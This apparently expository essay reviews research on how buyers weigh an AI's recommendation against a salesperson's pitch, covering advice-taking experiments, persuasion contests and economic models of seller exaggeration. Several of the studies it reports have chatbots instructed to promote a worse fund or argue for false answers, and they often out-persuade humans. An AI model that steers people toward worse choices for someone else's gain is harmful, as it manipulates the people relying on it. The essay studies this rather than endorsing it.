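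The researchers attribute this to what the experts thought an AI could know. Experts judge an investment partly on explicit knowledge, such as facts and figures, and partly on tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to put into words. They trusted the AI only with explicit knowledge. They believed that explicit criteria alone could justify rejecting an investment, so the AI could have good grounds for a "no", but that a "yes" needed both kinds of knowledge. When the AI recommended investing, the experts assessed the tacit side themselves and often disagreed with the AI. They did not treat a "yes" and a "no" from a human adviser so differently, which suggests that a general fear of losing money was not the cause.

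If buyers reason like this, an AI's "do not buy" is a serious obstacle for a salesperson. But the reasoning holds only when the recorded facts alone can rule out a purchase. A machine that looks overpriced in the firm's records may be worth buying if the manufacturer's engineers arrive within an hour whenever it breaks down. A salesperson who persuades the manager that such unrecorded strengths can make up for the price gives her a reason to treat the AI's "no" as sceptically as its "yes". The salesperson may be misleading her or correcting a real error, since experts who accept an AI's rejections but scrutinise its approvals will tend to miss good purchases unless someone argues for them.

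Medical patients showed a different asymmetry. Detjen, Densky and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Trusted for a Second Opinion?*, gave 339 people a breast-screening scenario with recommendations from a physician and an AI. When the two conflicted, 97% followed the physician, apparently in cases where the physician was the one advising a biopsy, and 66% followed the AI if it advised one. On that reading, these are the shares who chose the biopsy:

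| | AI advised a biopsy | AI advised against |
|---|---|---|
| Physician advised a biopsy | 99% | 97% |
| Physician advised against | 66% | 25% |

An AI's "no" made almost no difference when the physician said "yes". But an AI's "yes" raised the share choosing a biopsy from 25% to 66% when the physician said "no". The reverse happened with the investment experts, for whom the AI's "no" was the influential answer.

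The likely reason is that refusing a biopsy risks missing a cancer, while refusing an investment keeps the money safe. In both studies, the AI had more influence when it recommended the more cautious choice. Detjen and colleagues attribute their result to risk aversion, but Basu and colleagues explain theirs in terms of knowledge, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. For a machine purchase, waiting is usually the cautious choice, which would help an AI that recommends waiting. A salesperson could try to change that by arguing that the old machine is about to fail.

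Professionals don't always follow an AI's warning. Iversen (2025) reports in *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases* that, in a Stockholm breast screening trial of about 55,000 women, radiologists were less likely to call women back for further tests when only the AI had flagged their scans. Yet the AI's flags were more likely than a radiologist's to indicate a real cancer, according to Murphy in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Like the investment experts, the radiologists seem to have been reluctant to act on an AI's positive finding without human support.

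### What patients and students say they would do

Humans have a much bigger lead in surveys that ask about a conflict in general terms. Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021), in *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, questioned 229 patients in Cologne in early 2020. Of the 159 who took a side on whose diagnosis to follow, 96% chose the physician. Of all the patients, 67% chose the physician, 3% chose the AI, and about a quarter were undecided.

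Confidence in an AI's knowledge did not make these patients want to follow it. They rated AI above physicians at planning treatment according to the latest science, but only 8 of the 154 who took a side on treatment would have followed the AI over the physician.

Future doctors gave similar answers. McLennan, Meyer and colleagues surveyed 844 students starting medical school in Munich in October 2019 (*German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 2022). When a physician and a "well-tested and accurate" AI disagree about treatment, 82.5% of the students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail, and 8.4% agreed that the AI's should.

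Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and they recorded what people thought should happen, not what they did. The question people are asked makes a large difference. Hardly any of the Cologne patients said they would put an AI's diagnosis above a physician's, but two thirds of participants in the later experiment followed an AI that recommended a biopsy against a physician's advice.

A disagreement can also damage trust in the human. In a study of 600 women in Milan, average trust in a radiologist was 90.1 out of 100 in the comparison scenario and 73.0 when an AI disagreed without explanation, according to EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography*. The women were not choosing whom to follow, but if salespeople lose trust in a similar way, an AI's conflicting recommendation could make buyers less receptive to a pitch before they hear it.

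### The experiment that seems to be missing

No published experiment appears to test a live pitch by a paid human against an AI recommendation in the same decision. Pal and colleagues showed people both sources, but without a conversation or a real choice. The film-review experiments had real choices with small bonuses, but the human gave only a one-word answer. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experimental study of AI advice for patients in outpatient care, comes closer in subject. Outpatient care is a market where better-informed experts can recommend unnecessary treatment.

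Existing evidence supports conflicting predictions. *Till Tech Do Us Part* found that fear of betrayal made people less willing to hand decisions to human financial experts, but not to algorithmic ones. This reluctance to take the human's advice reduced their later earnings by 20%. A salesperson's commission gives buyers good reason to fear betrayal, which should make them more likely to follow the AI. But the film-review experiments suggest that even an uninformative objection can turn people away from a correct AI, so a salesperson's objection should draw some buyers away from it.

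To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could have participants play purchasing managers who decide whether to buy each of a series of machines. The researchers would set each machine's true value in advance and pay participants the value of what they bought minus its price, or an amount based on that difference. They would then know which decisions were mistakes, including decisions not to buy. Each participant would be randomly assigned to one of four groups and would write down a first estimate before hearing any advice.

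| Group | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| No advice | How well people choose alone |
| AI recommendation only | How often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong |
| Live pitch only | How far a salesperson moves people when no AI opposes the pitch |
| AI recommendation and live pitch | Whom people follow when the two disagree |

The most useful comparison is between the second and fourth groups, on machines that the AI recommends against. Any extra purchases in the fourth group are mistakes caused by the pitch if the AI is right, and corrections if it is wrong. The AI therefore has to make some real errors, because otherwise the experiment could only show that salespeople do harm.

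Other participants would play the salespeople, talk to the buyers live and earn a commission on each sale. In some conversations they would earn a flat fee instead, to show how much the commission changes what they say and how buyers respond. In others, a chatbot would make the pitch, with the same commission shown on the screen, to test whether a human seller has an advantage. The salespeople would also need private information about some machines but not others, so researchers could tell whether buyers were responding to facts or to pressure. Varying the claimed values from round to round would let researchers estimate separately how much weight buyers give the AI and the salesperson.

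The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 30% of buyers who hear no sales pitch choose a machine against the AI's advice, and 40% of those who hear one do. With one decision per buyer, researchers would need about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need dozens of salespeople, because with only three, one unusually persuasive person could produce the whole result.

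## How far can a seller sway a buyer?

In one recent experiment, the share of buyers who chose the better of two investment funds fell from 64% to 49% when people were paid to promote the worse one, and to about 35% when a chatbot promoted it. In most of the recent experiments, an AI arguing by text also persuaded more people than a human did. But the AI in those experiments had a side to argue and could answer objections, while the purchasing manager's AI may only display its figure of $16,000.

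### What sellers on commission recommend

Field studies of sellers mostly record what the seller says. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), Anagol, Cole and Sarkar sent people posing as customers to life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that paid them high commissions, even though another product on the market would have left the customer better off whatever happened. If a customer arrived with a mistaken belief about insurance, the agents tended to go along with it.

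In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained visitors with different portfolios to ask financial advisers for help. The advisers often encouraged mistakes that earned the advisers money, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. They also pushed funds with higher fees on visitors who already held a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio.

The visitors in both studies worked for the researchers, so the results show how sellers behave but don't measure how far real customers follow them. Customers do, however, buy products that are worse than an available alternative. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites work by Egan on otherwise identical securities, which found that the worse one still sold when brokers gained from promoting it. The paper also cites evidence that some advisers invest their own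 money in the costly products they recommend. A manager who watches a salesperson for signs of dishonesty may therefore find none, because the salesperson believes the pitch.

Buyers who cannot judge a product may judge the seller instead. Psychologists call the habit of assuming that a confident speaker is more knowledgeable and credible the "confidence heuristic". Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, cite research on this habit and note that confidence can count against a speaker whose claims turn out to be false. The heuristic works if people sound sure only when they know something, but a commission gives salespeople a reason to sound sure even when they don't. A buyer may also not learn for a year whether a machine is as reliable as the salesperson said.

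Telling the buyer about the commission may not protect them from biased advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants estimated the value of coins in a jar, using figures suggested by advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers were paid more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested even higher figures when this incentive was disclosed. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough. The researchers suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned, and that they also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

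Suppose the salesperson would normally claim that the machine is worth 24,000 dollars, and the manager would subtract 1,000. After disclosing his commission, he claims 27,000, and she subtracts 3,000. Her estimate rises from 23,000 to 24,000 dollars, even though she discounts his claim by three times as much.

Anagol and colleagues found that disclosure can also fail because agents avoid it. When a new rule made agents reveal their commission on one type of insurance, they switched to recommending other high-commission products the rule didn't cover.

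### Two funds, one of them always worse

Greubel and colleagues measured how far buyers follow paid advice. Their experiment, which ran online in April and May 2026, had 3,700 participants. Those in the role of investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much to put into an index fund each time. Only then did they see the two providers they could invest through. Both funds tracked the same index, so they differed only in their fees. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%. An investor's final holding was

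(payment per period − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth

Growth is the same for both providers, so the better choice depends only on the size of the payment. Someone who pays in 45 units has 39.13 before growth with A (43 × 0.91) and 37.83 with B (39 × 0.97). Someone who pays in 100 has 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B. A is better for payments below 66.7 units and B for payments above that, so choosing the other provider is a mistake regardless of how the index performs or how much risk an investor likes.

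Some investors chose alone, and others first had a text chat with an adviser. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor picked the provider that researchers had randomly assigned to the adviser. In two other groups, the adviser was a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and instructed to promote a randomly drawn provider. One group saw it as a neutral adviser, while the other saw it as their bank's, and the £2.50 went to a participant playing the bank. A smaller group chatted with people who reported working as financial advisers. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

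| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |

Ordinary participants raised the share of good choices by about 16 points when they promoted the good fund and lowered it by about 15 when they promoted the bad one. Chance decided which fund they promoted, so these effects nearly cancel. The average share of good choices was 64.5%, almost exactly what investors managed alone. Whether paid advice helps a buyer depends on how often the seller's interest matches the buyer's, and in the Indian insurance market sellers earned more by selling the bad products.

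Investors may have simply picked the lower percentage fee, which is the right choice for people who invest a lot. Without advice, 87.7% of investors better off with B chose it, while only 28.1% of those better off with A chose A. Good advice helped investors better off with A the most, raising their share of good choices to 66.4% with a human and 85.6% with the bank's chatbot. Bad advice did the most harm to investors better off with B, whose share of good choices fell to 70.5% with a human and 47.9% with the bank's chatbot. Being able to choose well without advice was thus weak protection against bad advice, although people who are right because of a rule of thumb differ from experienced buyers who know why they are right.

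The investors' stakes were also tiny. At the index's average growth rate, choosing the wrong provider cost someone who invested 100 units about six pence, and no investor could expect to lose more than about nine. The human adviser stood to gain £2.50. A manager about to spend 20,000 dollars has much more reason to check the arithmetic than these investors did.

#### Knowing that someone profits

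Greubel and colleagues told investors that someone would earn a bonus depending on their choice, so they expected investors to be warier of the bank's chatbot than of the neutral one. They found no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit of up to about nine points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Investors also seem to have hardly noticed bad advice. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the bank's chatbot at 3.98 when it promoted the better fund and 3.76 when it promoted the worse one.

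This disclosure was weak, however, because investors did not know which choice would trigger the bonus and so could not correct for the bias. The manager, by contrast, knows exactly which option a machine salesperson favors. Still, a clearer warning may not be enough. Greubel and colleagues cite *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which persuasive chatbots led more people to choose sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

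#### Professional advisers

Ordinary participants are poor stand-ins for salespeople. When professional advisers promoted the worse fund, only 38.4% of investors chose the better one, about ten points fewer than with amateurs, though the evidence for a difference is weak. The figure for the two chatbots combined was 34.8%, close enough to the professionals' that the difference could easily be chance. When the better fund was promoted, the share of investors who chose it was 6.4 points lower with professionals than with chatbots, but the evidence for this difference is also weak. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, too few to tell whether practised human sellers are worse than chatbots at selling a bad product.

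It is also unclear what gave the chatbots their edge over people in general. Investors most often sent only one message, whether to a chatbot or a human, and both kinds of adviser argued mainly about fees. The chatbot may simply have understood the problem better. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, whereas more than a third of unaided investors got it wrong and many human advisers probably would have too. The researchers also had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was. These ratings accounted for most of the gap, but they don't show what made a message persuasive. The same model had also written the chatbot's messages, which could have biased its ratings, although a second model from another company gave similar results.

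### AI against practised persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with the strongest human persuaders tested against it so far. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of humans moved participants' ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

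| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

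The AI's lead was larger when people were asked to donate money. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Much of this advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the trained debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and accurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as inaccurate ones. A salesperson who knows a product well can also make many claims, at least when speaking rather than typing.

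In an earlier contest with older models, Liu and colleagues paid participants for correct answers in a ten-question quiz and paid human persuaders when quiz takers chose an assigned answer, right or wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a person did. The difference was small when the assigned answer was right (88.6% for Claude, 85.1% for people) and larger when it was wrong (45.7% against 35.4%). A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outperform people overall, but it did when arguing for wrong answers.

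Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank with use, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by about one point per question. The humans did as well at the end as at the start. When participants saw through one of Claude's false arguments, the rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Seeing through a human's false argument made almost no difference. This resembles the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people hold mistakes against an algorithm more than against a human. It suggests that a salesperson caught exaggerating loses less influence than an AI that gives a bad estimate.

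Liu and colleagues found signs that words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely", made Claude more persuasive. But in the study with debaters and canvassers, the AI used fewer such words than people did and was still more persuasive. Sounding certain may help, but it cannot be the general reason for AI's advantage.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) pooled 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall advantage for either AI or human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The individual results varied a great deal, and one of them came from the quiz experiment with Claude.

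Hölbling and colleagues ended their search for studies in May 2025, and some of the studies they pooled used GPT-3, which is several generations old. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message and could not reply. AI has probably improved since then, and conversation probably gives it more room to use its speed, but the meta-analysis cannot confirm this. The difference between conversations and single messages was not significant on its own. It became significant when the researchers also accounted for the topic and the model, but they warn that this analysis may be fitting noise because it had so few results.

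### How people learn to discount a bad adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how an adviser's influence changes as its mistakes accumulate. Participants answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. Depending on the group, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

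In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% adopted the AI's answer if it had been right in the previous four, and 61% did if it had been wrong in all four. In the second experiment, participants got no feedback, and the rates were nearly equal, at 90% and 89%.

People felt unsure about those questions. In the third experiment, the AI instead tried to talk participants out of a correct answer they had given with great confidence. With feedback, an AI with a perfect record succeeded 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong succeeded 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

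Purchasing managers rarely get prompt, clear feedback, since they see how a machine performs only after months of use. If they react like these participants, a poor AI or a dishonest salesperson will lose little influence over them in the meantime.

The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. These totals include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, participants adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%.

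A record of accuracy made the AI much more persuasive but hardly helped human advisers. In the final conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of participants, compared with 55% for an AI that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants gave human advisers little credit for being right because the advisers could not explain even correct answers well.

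The headline figures from this experiment are weaker evidence about trust in people than they appear. Participants did not know whether their adviser was human, and about half of those who had a human adviser thought it was an AI. The human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts or salespeople, and on about half of the questions they had to argue against their own answers. The people they advised earned nothing extra for a correct answer.

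#### Does the truth persuade better?

An adviser's truth advantage is how much more persuasive they are when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. Human advisers had a large truth advantage in the final conversation, winning 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. The AI won 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

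In Jones and colleagues' combined experiments, the AI's truth advantage was about one point for someone who began 50% confident in an answer and about 17 points for someone who began 90% confident. That is only partly reassuring, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A firm that expects the better argument to win when a human reviews the AI's advice is therefore relying on a weak effect, especially with buyers who have no firm view.

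Human advisers were also more persuasive when they believed their own advice. Those who argued for a false answer won 43% of the time if they had chosen it themselves and 26% if they had not. So a salesperson who sincerely overrates a machine may be harder to resist than one who knows it is overpriced. But these advisers were amateurs, and professional salespeople may have learned to hide their doubts.

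### When the AI only gives a recommendation

In the contests described so far, the AI argued for an assigned side and could answer doubts and keep offering reasons. Many of the systems that firms use give only a price, a score or a line such as "do not buy", perhaps with a short explanation. The contests therefore don't show that such a system would be as persuasive as a salesperson.

In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues had some participants discuss the question with the AI and showed others only a message stating which answer was correct. In the final round, the AI advice supported the same kind of false answer in both groups, but the conversation changed the minds of 42% of participants, compared with 17% for the message.

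Conversation also helped the AI more when it was right. In the first four rounds without feedback, the AI that could converse won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the correct answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. When the AI sent only a bare message, it won 25% and 32%, respectively. This result is exploratory, but it suggests that a correct recommendation without reasons is no more persuasive than a wrong one. The manager can't tell from the number 16,000 whether the AI has spotted a real problem with the machine or missed the reason it costs more.

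The closest comparison between a human pitch and a bare AI recommendation comes from separate experiments by Jones and colleagues. Human advisers won 33% of final conversations in which they argued for a false answer, while bare messages from an AI with a perfect record won 25%. The participants and questions differed, so the eight-point gap means little, but the bare messages did not show the large lead over people that AI had in conversation.

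#### If the AI could answer back

Suppose the manager can ask her firm's AI to respond to the salesperson's claims. The fund experiment allows a rough guess at the result, although no investor in it heard two advisers. The guess uses odds, meaning the share of investors who chose the better fund divided by the share who chose the worse one.

Without advice the odds were 63.7 / 36.3, or 1.75. A human promoting the worse fund cut them to 0.95, which is 0.54 times as high. The neutral chatbot promoting the better fund raised them to 6.8, which is 3.9 times as high. If each adviser has the same effect when both are present, the odds become

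1.75 × 0.54 × 3.9 = 3.7

and about 79% of investors choose the better fund. With a professional adviser in place of the amateur, the figure is 71%. Both are higher than the 64% who chose well without advice, so on these assumptions an AI that argues for the right choice more than makes up for a human who argues against it. If the AI is wrong and an amateur human is right, the same method gives 55%, which is worse than no advice at all.

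The assumption behind this could easily be wrong. In the film-review experiments by Lu, Wang and Yin, a second opinion made people less willing to follow the AI even when the AI was right. People who hear two fluent arguments may also decide that either could be right and return to their first view. And a seller who knows that the buyer will consult an AI has good reason to prepare for it.

A firm's AI may also argue less persistently than the ones in these experiments, which were instructed to win. When Maier and colleagues let a chatbot discuss charity donations without a side to defend, it affirmed most people's plans. Across the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI had a side to defend but still abandoned it in 4% of conversations, and in 11% of those where the participant disagreed and the answer it had to defend was false. All of these cases involved GPT-4.5. The newer GPT-5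 never abandoned its position in 702 conversations, but it too was instructed to persuade. If the manager already likes the machine, an AI that tends to agree with her may help her find reasons to buy it.

### What typed conversations leave out

A human seller is at a disadvantage when he has to type, but in the manager's office he can talk. In the 95 seconds a debater took to type 54 words, a seller speaking at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute could say nearly 240, almost as many as in one of the AI's messages. If the AI's lead comes mainly from how much it can say, talking should remove much of it. The human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' study also could not paste in prepared text, whereas a salesperson can bring brochures, test results and a demonstration.

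Being in the same room could help a salesperson in other ways. A salesperson can see the manager hesitate over the price and respond before she raises it. The manager may also find it harder to turn down someone sitting opposite her than to close a chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may persuade better, or worse, by voice or face to face. They cite two studies, neither involving a sale, that suggest any advantage may be small. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than as text. In the other, skilled, non-judgmental listening added nothing to the persuasive effect of video conversations.

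The time a buyer gives each adviser may matter as much as the adviser's skill. Participants in that study spent a median of 14 minutes with the AI because the researchers paid them to take part. A busy manager might glance at the AI's figure for a few seconds and then spend an hour with a visiting salesperson. The salesperson could sway her more even if the AI is more persuasive per minute.

The effect of persuasion can also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This fading comes too late for a manager who signed the contract on the day of the pitch. But if a purchase takes half a year, the effect of an early conversation with either adviser may have worn off by the time she decides, and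 a salesperson can call again the week before.

The largest omission from these experiments is long relationships, since all the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their results may not apply to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and they single out experienced salespeople as a group that might do better than the persuaders they tested. A salesperson who has supplied the manager's factory for ten years knows which arguments work on her, and she has seen how his earlier machines turned out. That history gives her some of the feedback that participants needed before they discounted a bad adviser. He could also lose the next order by overselling a machine, a risk that none of the paid persuaders in the experiments faced.

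## What does a seller do when the buyer can ask an AI?

A seller who expects some buyers to consult an AI can name a higher figure to cancel out the AI's influence. In a model by Liu and Sinchaisri, this works, but it also misleads buyers who never ask an AI. Buyers in the model take the seller's figure at face value, though, while real buyers often expect some exaggeration.

### Offsetting the AI's figure

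The model covers any adviser who wants a decision-maker to settle on a particular figure. Suppose a salesperson is selling a machine for 100,000 dollars and wants the buyer to think it is worth exactly that. The buyer's first estimate is 80,000 dollars. The salesperson has asked a public chatbot and knows that it also gives 80,000, but he doesn't know whether the buyer will ask it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
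|---|---|---|
| M | The buyer's first estimate, in thousands of dollars | 80 |
| A | The AI's figure | 80 |
| T | The valuation the seller wants the buyer to reach | 100 |
| S | The figure the seller names | He chooses it |
| p | The chance that the buyer asks the AI | Varies |
| s | How precise the buyer thinks the seller's figure is, relative to her own first estimate | 1 |
| a | How precise she thinks the AI's figure is, on the same scale | 2 |

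The buyer's final valuation is a weighted average of the figures she has:

final valuation without the AI = (M + s × S) / (1 + s)

final valuation with the AI = (M + s × S + a × A) / (1 + s + a)

In the example, a buyer who doesn't ask the AI moves halfway from 80 to the seller's figure, so the seller has to say 120 to bring her to 100. If she does ask the AI, the seller's figure gets only a quarter of the weight, so he has to say 160 to bring her to 100.

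He must choose one figure without knowing which kind of buyer he has. The model assumes that he minimises the average squared gap between the buyer's final valuation and his target. His best figure is then

S = T + (T − M) / s + k × (T − A)

where

k = p × a × (1 + s)² / (s × [(1 − p) × (1 + s + a)² + p × (1 + s)²])

The second term makes up for the buyer's own low estimate, and the third offsets the AI. The strength of the offset, k, is 0 if nobody asks the AI and rises to a/s, which is 2 here, if everybody does. If half of buyers ask, k is 0.4 and the seller says 100 + 20 + 8 = 128. That is much closer to the 120 he would say if nobody asked than to the 160 he would say if everybody did, because his figure has twice as much influence on buyers who don't ask. An error in it moves them twice as far off target, so their squared error is four times as large.

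| Share of buyers who ask the AI | Seller says | Buyers who don't ask end at | Buyers who ask end at | Seller's average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 100 | – | 0 |
| A quarter | 123.1 | 101.5 | 90.8 | 23.1 |
| Half | 128 | 104 | 92 | 40 |
| Two thirds | 133.3 | 106.7 | 93.3 | 44.4 |
| Nine in ten | 147.7 | 113.8 | 96.9 | 27.7 |
| All | 160 | – | 100 | 0 |

Both kinds of buyer end up higher as more buyers ask the AI. If the machine is worth 80, each buyer gains by asking the AI but loses when other buyers ask it. Once all buyers ask it, they end up at 100, the same as if the AI did not exist.

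The seller misses his target by the most when two thirds of buyers ask an AI. When he knows for certain whether a buyer has asked, he doesn't miss at all. Buyers therefore benefit when he can't tell whether they have asked, but hiding this may be hard in a long relationship because people seem to have settled habits. In ten rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment, the 69 participants could see an outside AI's recommendation only by typing a code within a few seconds. Twenty never saw it. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 29 people saw it both times, 28 saw it neither time and 12 saw it once. If everyone had been equally likely to look in each round, about 34 would have seen it once.

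Greater trust in the AI protects the buyers who ask it, up to a point where the seller more or less stops trying to persuade them. If half of buyers ask the AI and consider it 18 times as precise as their own estimate, the seller says only 123.6, and the buyers who ask end at 82.2.

An honest adviser would use the same formula. If the machine is worth 100 and the AI has undervalued it, an expert who wants buyers to reach the right figure would also say 128. Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of this, in which a firm's AI gave figures that erred in the opposite direction from the outside AI's. Participants' final forecasts were off by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the firm's AI made no such adjustment, but the difference could be due to chance. A buyer who sees a seller's figure well above the AI's can't tell from the gap alone whether the seller is correcting the AI's mistake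 or exploiting her.

### What holds the seller back

Minimizing the squared miss is an odd goal for a seller on commission. A buyer who ends at 104 counts as just as bad as one who ends at 96, although only the first would buy the machine. A seller who only needed each buyer to reach 100 would say 160 to everyone and always make the sale. Few salespeople quote figures that high, so something else must restrain them.

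One restraint on exaggeration is that it can lose a seller later orders. Liu and Sinchaisri extend the model by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the human adviser's figure and some benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is an honest figure of 80 and the penalty is 0.156 times the squared distance. The seller then says 104.6 if nobody asks the AI, 104.0 if half do and 102.9 if all do. His figure falls slightly because exaggeration has less effect on buyers who ask, while the penalty for it stays the same. Buyers who don't ask end at about 92 whether nobody else asks or half do, so other people's checking no longer hurts them, though it does again if the penalty is much smaller.

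An outside salesperson can put his question to a public chatbot, but he can only guess what the purchasing manager's own system will recommend, because it uses her firm's records. In the model, he names a figure that offsets his best guess, just as he would if he were sure of it. Wrong guesses make him miss his target more often, but the risk of guessing wrong gives him no reason to exaggerate less. He may also try to influence the AI's figure directly.

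### Buyers who expect exaggeration

The other restraint on the seller is that buyers may not believe him. Liu and Sinchaisri leave this out of their model, and acknowledge that their decision-maker does not try to work out why the adviser chose a figure. If buyers knew that the seller added 20, they would subtract 20. He would then add 40, they would subtract 40, and before long they would learn nothing from his figure.

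In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel showed that a biased adviser can credibly tell a listener who reasons this way only a range in which the truth lies. The adviser can be more informative when his interests are closer to the listener's. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because the adviser can make any claim without penalty and the listener cannot verify it.

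For example, suppose a machine is equally likely to be worth anything from 60 to 100. The seller knows its value and wants the buyer to overestimate it by 5. He can credibly tell her only whether it is worth more or less than 70. She values it at 65 if he says less and 85 if he says more. If it is worth exactly 70, he wants her to think 75, which is equally far from both, so he doesn't mind which he says. If it is worth less than 70, he prefers her to think 65, and if it is worth more, he prefers 85, so she can believe him either way. If he wanted her to overestimate it by 10 or more, nothing he said would be credible. The same is true of a seller who wants the highest possible valuation whatever the machine is worth.

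A seller who tries to offset the AI's advice doesn't mislead buyers like these on average, because they discount whatever he adds. They still learn less from him than they would from an honest adviser.

Real buyers probably fall somewhere in between. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had one participant learn a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and send a message about it to another, who had to guess it. When the sender gained most from a guess 4 above the truth, messages were inflated but still informative, although the theory predicted they would carry no information. When senders said 5, the number averaged 3.25. Receivers relied on the messages more than the theory predicted, and some always believed them. Participants did not clearly learn to behave differently over 31 rounds.

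If some buyers are trusting and the rest are sceptical, sceptics can make things worse for the trusting ones, much as buyers who ask an AI do in Liu and Sinchaisri's model. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, describe a case in which the seller adds

his bias / share of buyers who are trusting

to the true value. Sceptical buyers subtract this amount and learn the truth, while trusting buyers believe the whole figure. If the seller wants buyers to overestimate by 5 and half of them are trusting, he adds 10. If only one in five is trusting, he adds 25. The average error across all buyers is 5 in both cases, but fewer people bear it and each is further off. This assumes that there is no upper limit on what the machine could be worth. With a limit, he can't inflate the highest values enough, and his claims about the best machines become vague.

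#### When the buyer knows more

An AI's estimate may also change how much a seller is willing to reveal. In *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, Ishida and Shimizu found that a better-informed listener generally learns less from a biased adviser. If she knows as much as he does, even a tiny bias stops him from telling her anything. In *Cheap talk with two-sided private information*, Moreno de Barreda identifies two opposing effects. A listener with her own information can choose fairly well even after a vague message, so vagueness harms the adviser less. But he doesn't know how she will act on that information, which gives him a reason to be clearer if he dislikes risk.

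The first effect can outweigh the benefit of the extra information. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) cites Chen (2012), who shows that more informative public news can leave the listener worse off because the adviser says less. The manager could lose overall if the AI gives her a decent estimate of the machine's value but makes the salesperson less forthcoming about things only he knows, such as how often earlier buyers needed repairs.

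### How many people check

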